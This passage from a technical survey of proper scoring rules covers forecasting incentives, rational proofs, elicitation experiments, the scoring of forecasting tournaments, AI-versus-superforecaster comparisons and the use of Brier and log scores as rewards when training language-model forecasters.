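To find when the expert should stop, suppose she has flipped n times and now believes q. One more flip will move her belief up or down, and the two possible new beliefs are 1/(n + 3) apart, so their variance is q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². For small changes, the value of an investigation is half the weight times the variance. The next flip is therefore worth about

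½·w(q)·q(1 − q)/n².

It stops being worth its cost when n reaches about √(p(1 − p)·w(p)/(2c)), since by then q is close to p. The typical error of an estimate from n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n). Substituting for n, her typical error is (2c·p(1 − p)/w(p))^(1/4). Averaging over all values of p gives the incentivisation index:

Ind = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (p(1 − p)/w(p))^(1/4) dp.

Neyman and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently well-behaved rules, the average absolute error approaches 0.95·c^(1/4)·Ind as c, the cost of a flip, shrinks. A rule with a lower index therefore produces more accurate forecasts when c is small enough. The theorem doesn't establish how small c must be, but simulations gave similar results at larger values.

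The next table applies these formulas with a penalty per flip of one millionth of the perfect expert's average reward. The boosting loss, introduced in the first section, puts even more weight near 0 and 1 than the log score does.

| Rule | Flips if p = 0.5 | Flips if p = 0.05 | Average flips | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best for average error | 1,230 | 2,860 | 1,990 | 0.0076 |
| boosting loss | 1,530 | 2,310 | 1,830 | 0.0077 |
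| log score | 1,610 | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0.0078 |
| Brier score | 1,730 | 750 | 1,360 | 0.0084 |
| spherical score | 1,840 | 510 | 1,250 | 0.0089 |

Under the log score, the forecaster flips the coin about equally often whatever its bias, because the score's weight 1/(p(1 − p)) cancels the factor p(1 − p) in the variance of her estimate. Under the Brier score, she stops flipping much sooner when the coin rarely lands heads.

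The differences in average error are modest, partly because error is hard to reduce by paying more. Multiplying all rewards by 16 makes her flip four times as often, which only halves her error. So even though the differences are modest, someone who pays by the Brier score would have to offer about a third more than someone who pays by the log score to get the same average error.

The best rule follows from a trade-off between thresholds. Extra weight at a threshold t above one half raises the reward only for experts whose final belief is beyond t, and the scale of the rewards limits the total:

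∫ from 1/2 to 1 of (1 − t)²·w(t) dt = 1.

Weight near 0 or 1 uses little of this budget. Minimising the index under this constraint gives a weight proportional to t^0.2·(1 − t)^(−1.4) for t above one half, and its mirror image below. Near 1, this weight grows faster than the log score's, which grows as 1/(1 − t), and slightly more slowly than the boosting loss's, which grows as (1 − t)^(−1.5).

The answer changes if large errors matter more. Neyman and colleagues also minimise the average of the error raised to a power. The next table shows how close each common rule comes to the best possible rule by that measure. A value of 1 means the two are equally good.

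| What we want to minimise | Boosting loss | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average error | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.853 |
| average squared error | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.899 |
| average fourth power | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| average 16th power | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| average 128th power | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that the rules that do best for low powers penalize confident mistakes most heavily. For very high powers, only the largest errors count, so the best rule makes the typical error the same for every coin. Its weight is proportional to t(1 − t), and it is listed in the first section's table as the rule with no common name.

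Surprisingly, the Brier score ranks only third of the four at minimising average squared error, because the expert pays for the flips. Someone who cared about squared error and paid for her own flips would stop exactly when a Brier-scored expert does, if the expert's rewards matched her stakes. An employer who pays only for the forecast would like the expert to flip more often, and the log score and the boosting loss get the expert to do so for the same average pay. These results help an employer get more flips from a fixed budget, but they don't show that the extra flips are worth their cost to the expert.

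### The strongest incentive under a payment cap

Neyman and colleagues fix the average reward, but an employer may instead have to limit the largest payment. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) consider a forecaster who can either make an effort and receive new information or keep her original belief. They look for the proper rule with payments between 0 and 1 that makes the effort most worthwhile.

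The best rule for motivating a forecaster to carry out investigation X is a simple bet in which the employer pays her a dollar if her report is on the right side of 50%. If her belief starts at 50%, she expects 50 cents without investigating. If X would move her belief to 40% or 60%, she expects 60 cents after investigating, so X is worth 10 cents to her. If the employer instead pays a dollar minus the Brier loss, X is worth only 1 cent. If she values the time X takes at 5 cents, she will investigate under the bet but not under the Brier payment.

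For Y, the bet must be fair at 5%. A forecaster who reports more than 5% gets a dollar if the event happens, and one who reports less gets 5.3 cents if it doesn't. Either choice is worth 5 cents before she investigates. Afterwards she expects either 5.3 cents or 10 cents, so Y is worth 2.6 cents to her, compared with 0.25 cents under the Brier payment.

This follows from the formula for the value of an investigation. The saving G(t) is always largest when t equals the forecaster's original belief, which Li and colleagues call the prior mean, μ. A cap on payments limits the rule's total weight, so it is best to put all of that weight at this threshold. The cap allows a weight of 1/max(μ, 1 − μ) there. The Brier score spreads its weight over all thresholds, including many where the investigation makes no difference.

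Li and colleagues prove that if an investigation is worth v under the best rule, it may be worth as little as v² under the Brier score. X is an example of this worst case, since 0.01 is the square of 0.1. An investigation that only moves a 50% belief to 49% or 51% is worth 0.01 under the bet and 0.0001 under the Brier score, a hundred times less. The ratio is much smaller when the forecaster can learn a lot. An investigation that settles a 50% question is worth 0.5 under the bet and 0.25 under the Brier score.

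The bet has two drawbacks. First, it is proper but not strictly proper, so the employer learns only whether the forecaster's probability is above or below the threshold. A small adjustment makes it strictly proper and barely weakens the incentive, but the forecaster then gains almost nothing by stating the exact number. Second, the employer has to know the forecaster's original belief. The bet designed for X would give the forecaster no reason to carry out Y, because her belief would stay below 50% whatever she found.

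For an employer who doesn't know the original belief, the Brier score looks much better. Any fixed rule with capped payments must put little weight on some range of thresholds, and an investigation that matters only in that range will earn almost nothing. If an investigation would be worth 0.01 under the best rule, the Brier score guarantees it a value of at least 0.0001, and Li and colleagues show that no fixed rule can guarantee more than about 0.0009. In general, the Brier score's guarantee is within a factor of 32 of the best possible, though this bound is loose. The log score has no such guarantee because it can't fit under any cap without clipping.

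With several questions, averaging the scores can also weaken the incentive. Suppose there are ten questions, each with a probability of 50%, and effort would reveal the answer to one of them, chosen at random. If the employer pays 10 cents for each correct answer, the effort raises the forecaster's expected pay by 5 cents. If she can instead choose one question and earn a dollar for answering it correctly, the effort raises her expected pay by 50 cents. Li and colleagues prove that letting her choose is optimal when the possible results are distributed symmetrically. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies capped payments for a single event when the forecaster dislikes risk.

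### Paying for an answer that nobody can check

A scoring rule can also be used to pay for a computation. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) imagine that King Arthur, who can do only fast computations, wants an answer from the wizard Merlin, who can compute anything but works only for money. In a rational proof, Arthur pays Merlin by a formula under which the right answer has the highest expected reward. Arthur never checks the answer, whereas in an ordinary proof Merlin would have to convince him that it is right.

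In the main example, a logical formula has n variables, each true or false, and Arthur wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ possible assignments make the formula true. Merlin states a number y. Arthur then picks an assignment at random and tests whether it makes the formula true, which takes little time. He treats y/2ⁿ as Merlin's forecast probability that the formula comes out true, and pays Merlin 2 dollars minus twice the Brier loss.

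If the true proportion is p and Merlin's answer implies a proportion of x, his expected reward is

2 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(x − p)².

This is highest when x = p, so Merlin does best by giving the exact count. The count is already determined, but Arthur chooses an assignment at random, which creates the uncertainty that a scoring rule requires.

Rational proofs can cover every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions a fast algorithm can recognise, with a single message from Merlin. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, ordinary single-message proofs can't even cover all the corresponding yes/no questions. But if Arthur and Merlin can exchange many messages, ordinary and rational proofs can establish the same answers.

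Azar and Micali use the Brier score because Arthur's budget is limited and the log score has no bound. But they note that the Brier score can be hard for Arthur to compute when Merlin forecasts something with a huge number of possible outcomes, because Arthur has to add up the squares of all the stated probabilities. Only the log score avoids this sum, because it is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. So no proper rule solves both problems. In the counting example the sum is easy because the random test has just two outcomes.

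However, the incentive for an exact answer is extremely weak. If Merlin's count is wrong by one, x differs from p by 1/2ⁿ, and his expected reward falls by 2/4ⁿ dollars. That is about two trillionths of a dollar with 20 variables and about 10⁻⁶⁰ dollars with 100.

If Merlin's time were worth anything to him, he would therefore not count exactly. He could test 10,000 random assignments and report the proportion that made the formula true. His expected reward would be at most 0.005 cents below the maximum, however many variables the formula had. An exact count could take him longer than the age of the universe. Azar and Micali avoid this problem by assuming that Merlin loses nothing by computing.

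*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) considers a lazy prover, who gives the right answer only if it raises his pay by some minimum amount. The utility gap is the amount that a wrong answer costs him. Arthur can always widen the gap by paying more, but in the counting example with 20 variables, he would have to offer a maximum payment of about 1.1 trillion dollars to make an error of one cost Merlin a dollar.

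Changing the rule helps only a little. For small errors, switching to another smooth rule changes only the weight w(p) that multiplies the squared error. The log score's weight is large when solutions are rare. If only one assignment makes the formula true and Merlin answers two, his excess log loss is about 0.3/2ⁿ. For 20 variables, this is more than a hundred thousand times the penalty under Azar and Micali's payment, but still less than a millionth of a dollar. Suppose Arthur only wants to know whether more than half of the assignments make the formula true. He can offer a bet like the one for X and pay a dollar if the result of the random test matches Merlin's answer. When the count is one above half, the right answer earns 2/2ⁿ dollars more on average than the wrong one, and this difference also shrinks exponentially as n grows.

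Researchers have therefore looked for computations with larger gaps. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) discusses a requirement that every suboptimal strategy reduce the prover's reward by a noticeable amount, which seems too strong even for some of Azar and Micali's own protocols. A weaker version requires this loss only for strategies that make the final answer wrong with noticeable probability. *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) describes 2014 work by Guo and colleagues that assumes a prover with limited computing power. Their method uses a single round and lets Arthur check in less time than it takes to read the whole input, but it covers only functions that circuits of very low depth can compute, which leaves out hard counting problems.

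### People who don't follow the formula

Small rewards for accuracy matter even when the forecaster has nothing to compute, because she may not understand the rule or may want something other than the highest expected score. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) reports a test of this with undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the experimenters told participants the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10. Participants then had to state that chance, so anyone who understood the task and wanted to win should have repeated the number.

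The experimenters paid them under the binarised scoring rule, which sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, here 8 dollars, at 1 minus the Brier loss. Economists favour this rule because anyone who wants the best chance of the prize does best by reporting honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

Suppose the chance of red is 80%. A participant who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue, which is 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%, which is 83% overall, so misstating the chance by ten points costs the participant only 8 cents on average. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer picked.

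All participants learned that honest reporting would give them the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 also saw the exact chances of winning for any report they considered. A second group saw these chances and had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third group saw no numbers about the incentives.

| Group | False reports, all rounds | When the chance was 50% | When it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% | Of these rounds, false reports toward 50% |
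|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the chances of winning | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Saw them and had a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Saw no numbers | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Explaining the incentives in detail made people about twice as likely to misreport. Of those who saw the chances of winning, 15% gave the correct number in every round, compared with 50% of those who did not see them. Another group started without this information but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

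For cases where the chance wasn't 50%, Danz and colleagues estimate that about 38% of the first group's false reports came from the task, since the group without numbers made these mistakes too. They attribute about 25% to difficulty in combining the two chances and the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives. Some participants explained afterwards that they liked the guaranteed 75%. The split is rough, because the calculator's effect was only borderline significant. But in a separate treatment, participants chose among the same pairs of chances without being asked for a belief, and most still didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance. This suggests that the incentives were a large part of the problem.

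The bias also appeared when participants had to work out an answer. After reporting the original chance, they saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and revised their estimates. When the correct answer was some way from both 50% and certainty, participants who saw the chances of winning reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who saw no numbers.

Such errors can change the conclusions of research that relies on stated beliefs. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see the numbers, the results matched the original study: men were more overconfident, and this helped explain why they competed more often. The gap in stated confidence disappeared when participants saw the numbers.

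*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias toward 50% by reanalyzing the original data rather than running a new experiment. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared incentive schemes of this kind online with asking people for no reward, and found that the schemes' theoretical advantages didn't always produce better data.

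These results support telling people that honest reporting is in their interest without showing them the formula, at least when they already have the information they need. The experiments didn't test whether a reward makes people look for more information. If the reward is meant to do that, hiding the formula is a drawback, because a forecaster who doesn't know how her score depends on her report can't work out whether X or Y is worth more to her.

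## What do forecasting tournaments show about the choice of rule?

In forecasting tournaments, many people, and now many AI systems, give probabilities for the same real questions, such as whether a government will fall by June. Anyone with the data can apply another scoring rule to the forecasts and see how the rankings change. Organisers have chosen different rules, with the Good Judgment Project and ForecastBench using the Brier score and Metaculus using the log score.

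### How the main tournaments keep score

The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed from 2011 to 2015 in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The project scored its volunteers with Brier's original, doubled score. Volunteers could change a forecast on any day, so their score on each question was the average of their daily scores while it was open. The top 2% were called superforecasters.

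A bounded score has an advantage with volunteers, because some of them will say 0% and be wrong. Greenberg (2018) explains why in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, drawing on his experience building a training app. With an unbounded score, one terrible prediction can outweigh all of a player's others, so the player may never recover and may stop trying. Comparing two players also takes many more predictions.

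Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, rescales the log score. If f is the probability given to what happened on a yes/no question, the baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ f).

A forecast of 0.5 scores 0 points, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. The site accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is about −897. A forecaster who says 0.99 gains 98.6 points if she is right and loses 564 if she is wrong, so one miss cancels almost six successes. Under the Brier score, one such miss cancels only about three successes, again measured against a forecast of 0.5.

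The site's peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question:

100 × (ln f − the average of ln f over the other forecasters).

A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 0.7 earns about 10 points if two others gave it 0.5 and 0.8. Metaculus averages both scores over the time the question is open.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares forecasters who answered different questions. It treats each Brier loss as the sum of a forecaster effect, the question's difficulty and noise, and ranks forecasters by their estimated effect. For questions taken from prediction markets, it uses the squared error of the market price as the difficulty. The final score, called the Brier Index, is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted average Brier loss. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, describes 100% as perfect, 50% as an uninformed guess and 0%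 as maximally wrong. Applied to a single question, the formula would score forecasters by absolute error, an improper rule that rewards exaggerated forecasts. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging over many questions, so the incentive to exaggerate is slight.

If everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's loss or the other forecasters' average cannot change the ranking. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirms this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where ranking AI models by their advantage over the market price gave the same order as the Brier score in every round. Replacing the Brier score with the log score, however, can change the order.

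### Ten forecasters and twenty-one questions

Merkle and Steyvers tested how much it changes. Their data covered over 1,000 forecasters and 200 questions, from a website that collected the public's forecasts of world events for the same IARPA programme. People chose which questions to answer, so it was hard to find a group who had all answered the same ones. The largest such group they compared had ten people and 21 yes/no questions. They scored these forecasts with rules from the beta family, which includes the Brier score (α = β = 1) and the log score (α = β = 0). The last column below uses α = 9 and β = 3, which puts most of the weight on thresholds around 0.75.

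| Forecaster | Brier loss (rank) | Log loss (rank) | Rank when α = 9, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 (1) | 0.61 (3) | 2 |
| 9 | 0.15 (2) | 0.78 (5) | 4 |
| 1 | 0.16 (3) | 1.08 (10) | 3 |
| 5 | 0.17 (4) | 0.49 (1) | 5 |
| 6 | 0.20 (5) | 1.00 (9) | 6 |
| 7 | 0.20 (6) | 0.58 (2) | 1 |
| 8 | 0.21 (7) | 0.99 (8) | 7 |
| 2 | 0.23 (8) | 0.70 (4) | 8 |
| 4 | 0.31 (9) | 0.94 (7) | 9 |
| 10 | 0.31 (10) | 0.87 (6) | 10 |

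The rank correlation between the Brier and log scores is only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Someone who always said 0.5 would have a Brier loss of 0.25, better than two of the ten forecasters, and a log loss of 0.693, better than seven.

Most of this disagreement comes from a few forecasts of 0 or 1 that turned out wrong. Merkle and Steyvers clipped these to 0.0001 and 0.9999. They could not publish the original forecasts, so they printed artificial ones with similar properties and the same Brier and log rankings. In these, forecaster 1 gave a probability of 0 to two events that happened. Those two forecasts account for 82% of his total log loss and 58% of his total Brier loss.

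Rescoring the artificial forecasts with tighter clipping brings the two rankings much closer together:

| Permitted range | Forecaster 1's rank under the log score | Rank correlation with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.9999 | 10th | 0.15 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 6th | 0.59 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 5th | 0.83 |

So the choice between the Brier and log scores may matter less here than a technical setting that few leaderboard readers would notice. With only ten forecasters, we also can't tell how often such reversals happen elsewhere.

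In their second, larger comparison, Merkle and Steyvers scored 624 people who had each answered at least eight questions against the crowd's average forecast on the same questions. Under the Brier score, the crowd average beat 519 of them (83%). Under a beta rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which puts most of its weight on low thresholds, the crowd average beat only 333 (53%).

The questions explain the drop, because "yes" always meant a change, such as a new war or the fall of a leader. The crowd was good at predicting that things would stay the same, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that did happen, and the second rule penalizes that heavily. The crowd's advantage was nearly the same under the Brier and log scores, and it stayed just above 80% for every rule tested with α equal to β. This suggests that comparing only the popular rules can make a conclusion look more robust than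 it is.

### Why other studies find close agreement

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found much closer agreement among the rules. On a single yes/no question, the Brier, log and spherical scores must rank people identically, because each improves whenever the probability given to the actual outcome rises. Their rankings can differ only on total scores across several questions or on questions with three or more possible answers.

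Bickel analyzed five years of exams taken by 1,030 students in a Stanford decision analysis course. Each exam had 15 questions with four possible answers each, and students assigned a probability to each answer. For total exam marks, the rank correlation was 0.991 between the Brier and log scores and 0.992 between the spherical and log scores.

These students had reason to avoid giving probabilities of zero, because the log score determined their marks. Merkle and Steyvers' volunteers were less careful to avoid them. The contrast suggests that how often two rules disagree depends partly on which rule the forecasters were trying to score well on. If so, rescoring old forecasts does not show what people would have forecast under another rule.

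An individual's rank can also change a lot between two rules even when the correlation is high. On one exam question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class if Bickel had replaced the log score with the Brier score. In an older experiment with 30 weather forecasters, one person moved 11 places between those two rules, although the correlation was 0.876.

Bickel prefers the log score for exams because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the right answer. A student who put more probability on the right answer therefore never gets a lower mark than one who put less. Under the Brier score this can happen, and on one question complaints about it could have involved 28% of the class. This is a strong argument for using the log score in exams, where students compare marks question by question. It doesn't apply to a tournament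 of yes/no questions, where every rule is local.

### The same disagreement among AI forecasters

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, give both scores for the same AI forecasts. They asked language models about events that had already happened, restricted the models to information from before a chosen date, and varied the tools available. They also tried live web search, which could turn up the answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, on 108 questions:

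| Setting | Correct answers | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 66.7% | 0.210 | 0.661 |
| Search of articles from before the date | 74.1% | 0.183 | 0.611 |
| Live web search | 91.7% | 0.077 | 0.702 |

With live search, the model did far better under the Brier score than with no tools, but slightly worse under the log score. Nine wrong answers out of 108, each assigning the true outcome a probability of about 0.0002, would produce nearly these figures. The model was right much more often with search, but it seems to have been almost certain when it was wrong.

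The two rules agreed when comparing similar models. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked in the same order under both scores in all six settings, as did the two DeepSeek models. The disagreements appeared when a change of tools altered both a model's confidence and how much information it had. For multiple-choice questions, Chi and colleagues scored only the confidence in the chosen answer, so these figures are not scores over all the options.

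### Rare events and small samples

A single extreme miss may be bad luck or evidence of a bad habit, and it takes many questions to tell which. Overconfidence about rare events can go unpunished for a while, as the earlier example of forecaster A showed, and how long depends on the scoring rule. For example, if every event has a true probability of 1%, one forecaster might always say 1% while a rival always says 0.1%. After 500 questions, the rival has a 12% chance of still being ahead under the Brier score, but only a 4% chance under the log score.

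The log score can reveal overconfidence about rare events sooner, provided the records are right. It can also take longer to stabilize when the total depends on one or two answers. Forecaster 1's log score may correctly reflect a habit of saying 0 too readily, but two misses among 21 questions are weak evidence of how he would do on the next thousand.

Rankings become fairly stable with more ordinary questions. Vaticinus Research split each ForecastBench round's market questions into random halves and compared the AI models' Brier rankings on each half. The average reliability was 0.87, with roughly 300 forecasts per model in a round. The Brier score therefore measures something consistent, but not necessarily the right thing, since a model can score well by repeating the market price. By a measure based on the log score, the models added almost no information to that price.

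Researchers can also use tournament data to test whether forecasters' fine distinctions between probabilities add accuracy. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to coarser values, as if people had used only a few phrases such as "likely" or "very unlikely". The rounding consistently reduced accuracy. They measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, but the finding did not depend on that choice or on the most extreme forecasts.

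How much a forecaster loses by rounding depends on the scoring rule. If an event has a true probability of 2% and she rounds it to 5%, her excess loss is 0.0009 under the Brier score and 0.012 under the log score. An organiser who cares about rare events should therefore let people report probabilities in finer steps near 0 and 1 than in the middle.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

Properness assumes that a forecaster wants the best expected score. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a safer one. Bickel worked out how far this would move her reports, putting the rules on a common scale where certainty in the right answer earns 1 and a report of 0.5 earns 0. He assumed exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion. If she believes p, her best report r satisfies

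r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × e^(−D/T),

where D is her score if the event happens minus her score if it doesn't, and T is her risk tolerance in the same units. The larger the gap D, the more she hedges toward 0.5.

Suppose one unit is worth $100 and her risk tolerance is $1,000, which means she would just about accept an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $500. If she believes the probability is 0.8, she should report 0.771 under the log score, 0.764 under the Brier score and 0.762 under the spherical score. The log score keeps her report closest to her belief because, on this scale, D is smaller under the log score for all but extreme reports.

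Bickel concludes that the log score is usually the least affected, but that the effect is small at ordinary stakes. The second conclusion seems more useful, since a difference of 0.007 between rules would rarely matter. Machete objects that utility need not be exponential or depend directly on the score, and Bickel notes that his comparison does not hold under every scaling.

### Why prizes reward exaggeration

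A prize for first place has a much larger effect, usually in the opposite direction. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Any strictly proper rule gives the same result, because the higher report always scores better when the event happens.

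Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this kind of contest in 2007. In their model, two forecasters care about both their score and finishing first, and the wish to finish first typically leads them to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Adding questions to a tournament weakens the incentive to exaggerate wildly, but contestants can still gain by misreporting. Suppose 100 contestants forecast ten independent events, each with a true probability of 0.9. If 99 of them say 0.9 every time and one says 0.99, she wins whenever all ten events happen, which has a 35% chance. If she also said 0.9, her chance of winning would be 1%. With 100 events, saying 0.99 wins 5.8% of the time under the Brier score and 0.8% under the log score, so it beats honesty only under the Brier score. But saying 0.91 would win 45% of the time under either score. The example is artificial, since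 real rivals disagree with each other and may exaggerate too.

Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of ranking highly. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball games explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

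Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest report must sometimes do just as well. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

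where a score is 1 minus the Brier loss. The others' scores do not depend on her report, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score.

In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, honest reports give the first forecaster a 48.5% chance of the prize if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Given her belief of 0.8, her overall chance is 50.5%. Reporting 0.95 instead would lower it to 49.4%.

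The drawback is that the better forecaster often loses. If the true probability is 0.8, the forecaster who knows it wins only 50.5% of the time. With 100 contestants, no forecaster, however good, can have more than a 2% chance of winning.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, it picks the best forecaster, but honesty is optimal only if forecasters regard the events as unrelated. If every event had a true probability of 0.8, and one forecaster always reported 0.8 while another always reported 0.9, the better forecaster would need about 27,000 events for a 95% chance of winning. Choosing the forecaster with the better total Brier score would require only about 170 events, provided both stayed honest.

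Neither version can use the log score, because the lottery needs bounded scores. Witkowski and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest can always favour whoever is better by the log score. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) considers a weaker requirement, that a forecaster's sensible reports stay within a small distance of her beliefs. This may suit many organisers better than a contest that ensures exact honesty but whose result depends so much on luck.

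### AI systems against human forecasters

By late 2026 the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters under both kinds of score. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the top ten bots on Metaculus with a team of ten professional forecasters. Their head-to-head score is a peer score with two contestants, so zero means equal performance and a negative score means the humans did better.

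| Season | Bot team's score | Did the humans win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

If all the questions were yes/no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the humans did, and a score of −0.26 would mean 0.3% less. Individual humans still took the top four places in the summer ranking, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, which was still running in August. De Neufville works with a company that enters such agents.

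ForecastBench reached a similar result with the Brier score. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

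The human forecasts date from 2024, so the two sides answered different questions and the comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment. The superforecasters' record includes only 57 resolved market questions, which together count as much as their 521 questions generated from databases. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

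Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes this objection in *Not So Fast*. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it adds that with new AI entries every two weeks, one may beat the human benchmark by chance. Both points are fair, but they apply less to Metaculus, where bots and professionals answer the same questions in the same season. Because the two platforms use different rules and both show near-parity, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of either rule. A more direct test would score one set of human and AI forecasts under both rules, but nobody has published one yet.

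### Can a tournament pick the rule?

Rescoring a tournament with a different rule shows which forecasters change rank and which answers cause the changes. It cannot show whether forecaster 1 or forecaster 5 was better, because that judgement requires choosing a rule. Waiting for next year's results doesn't help, since scoring those forecasts also requires a rule. But an organiser who has already chosen a target, such as low Brier loss next year, can test whether this year's Brier scores or log scores predict it better.

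Choosing the target requires knowing how people will use the forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers suggest starting with the threshold that matters most to users, which is determined by how harmful a false alarm is relative to a missed event. In their data, how tightly the weight was concentrated made little difference to the rankings when the threshold was between 0.2 and 0.8, but it could matter a good deal outside that range.

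Machete also bases the choice of rule on the harm that errors cause. Water companies that underestimate the risk of a drought may fail to restrict use in time, so he recommends the log score, which penalizes underestimates of a rare event's probability more than overestimates. Overestimating the chance of extreme inflation could start a rush to buy before prices rise, so he prefers the spherical score for inflation forecasts because it penalizes overestimates more. A central bank that feared missing an inflation crisis more than causing a panic would have reason to choose the log score instead.

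## Do language models trained under different proper rules become different forecasters?

Tournament organisers apply a scoring rule to forecasts that already exist. Developers of AI forecasters also use the rule as the reward in training, so it can affect how the forecaster makes predictions.

Training usually starts with questions about events that have already been settled. The model receives a question and only the information available before some cutoff date. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. A program scores that probability against the outcome, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), for example, takes questions from the prediction market Polymarket and pays the model 1 − (p − y)², which is one minus the Brier loss. *FutureWorld* (2026) pays minus the Brier loss, and −1 if the answer contains no valid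 probability, which is as bad as being certain and wrong. (Some rewards also pay the model for choosing the right answer, which the next section covers.)

Training with a proper scoring rule can improve a language model's forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), training reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's Brier loss from 0.215 to 0.192, though Polymarket's prices had a much lower loss of 0.151.

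A single outcome is a noisy guide to the right probability. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. A six has probability 1/6, but if the die lands on six, a forecast of 1 earns the highest reward. To test how much this matters, Levy trained a small model on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version of the reward used the correct answer. Another treated that answer as a percentage chance and used only a yes or no drawn at random with that chance. The model trained on random outcomes performed more like the model trained on correct answers in one of two runs, and more like a model rewarded only for using the right format in the other.

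### When the model outputs a probability directly

The rules' effects are easiest to see in a classifier that doesn't write any text. It computes a number z, called a logit, and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each training step moves z against the gradient of the loss. The derivative of a smooth proper loss with respect to p is (p − y)·w(p), and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so

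dL/dz = (p − y)·p(1 − p)·w(p).

For the log score, w(p) cancels p(1 − p), so the gradient is p − y. For the Brier score, the gradient is 2(p − y)·p(1 − p). The table gives both gradients for an event that does not happen.

| Forecast | Log gradient | Brier gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
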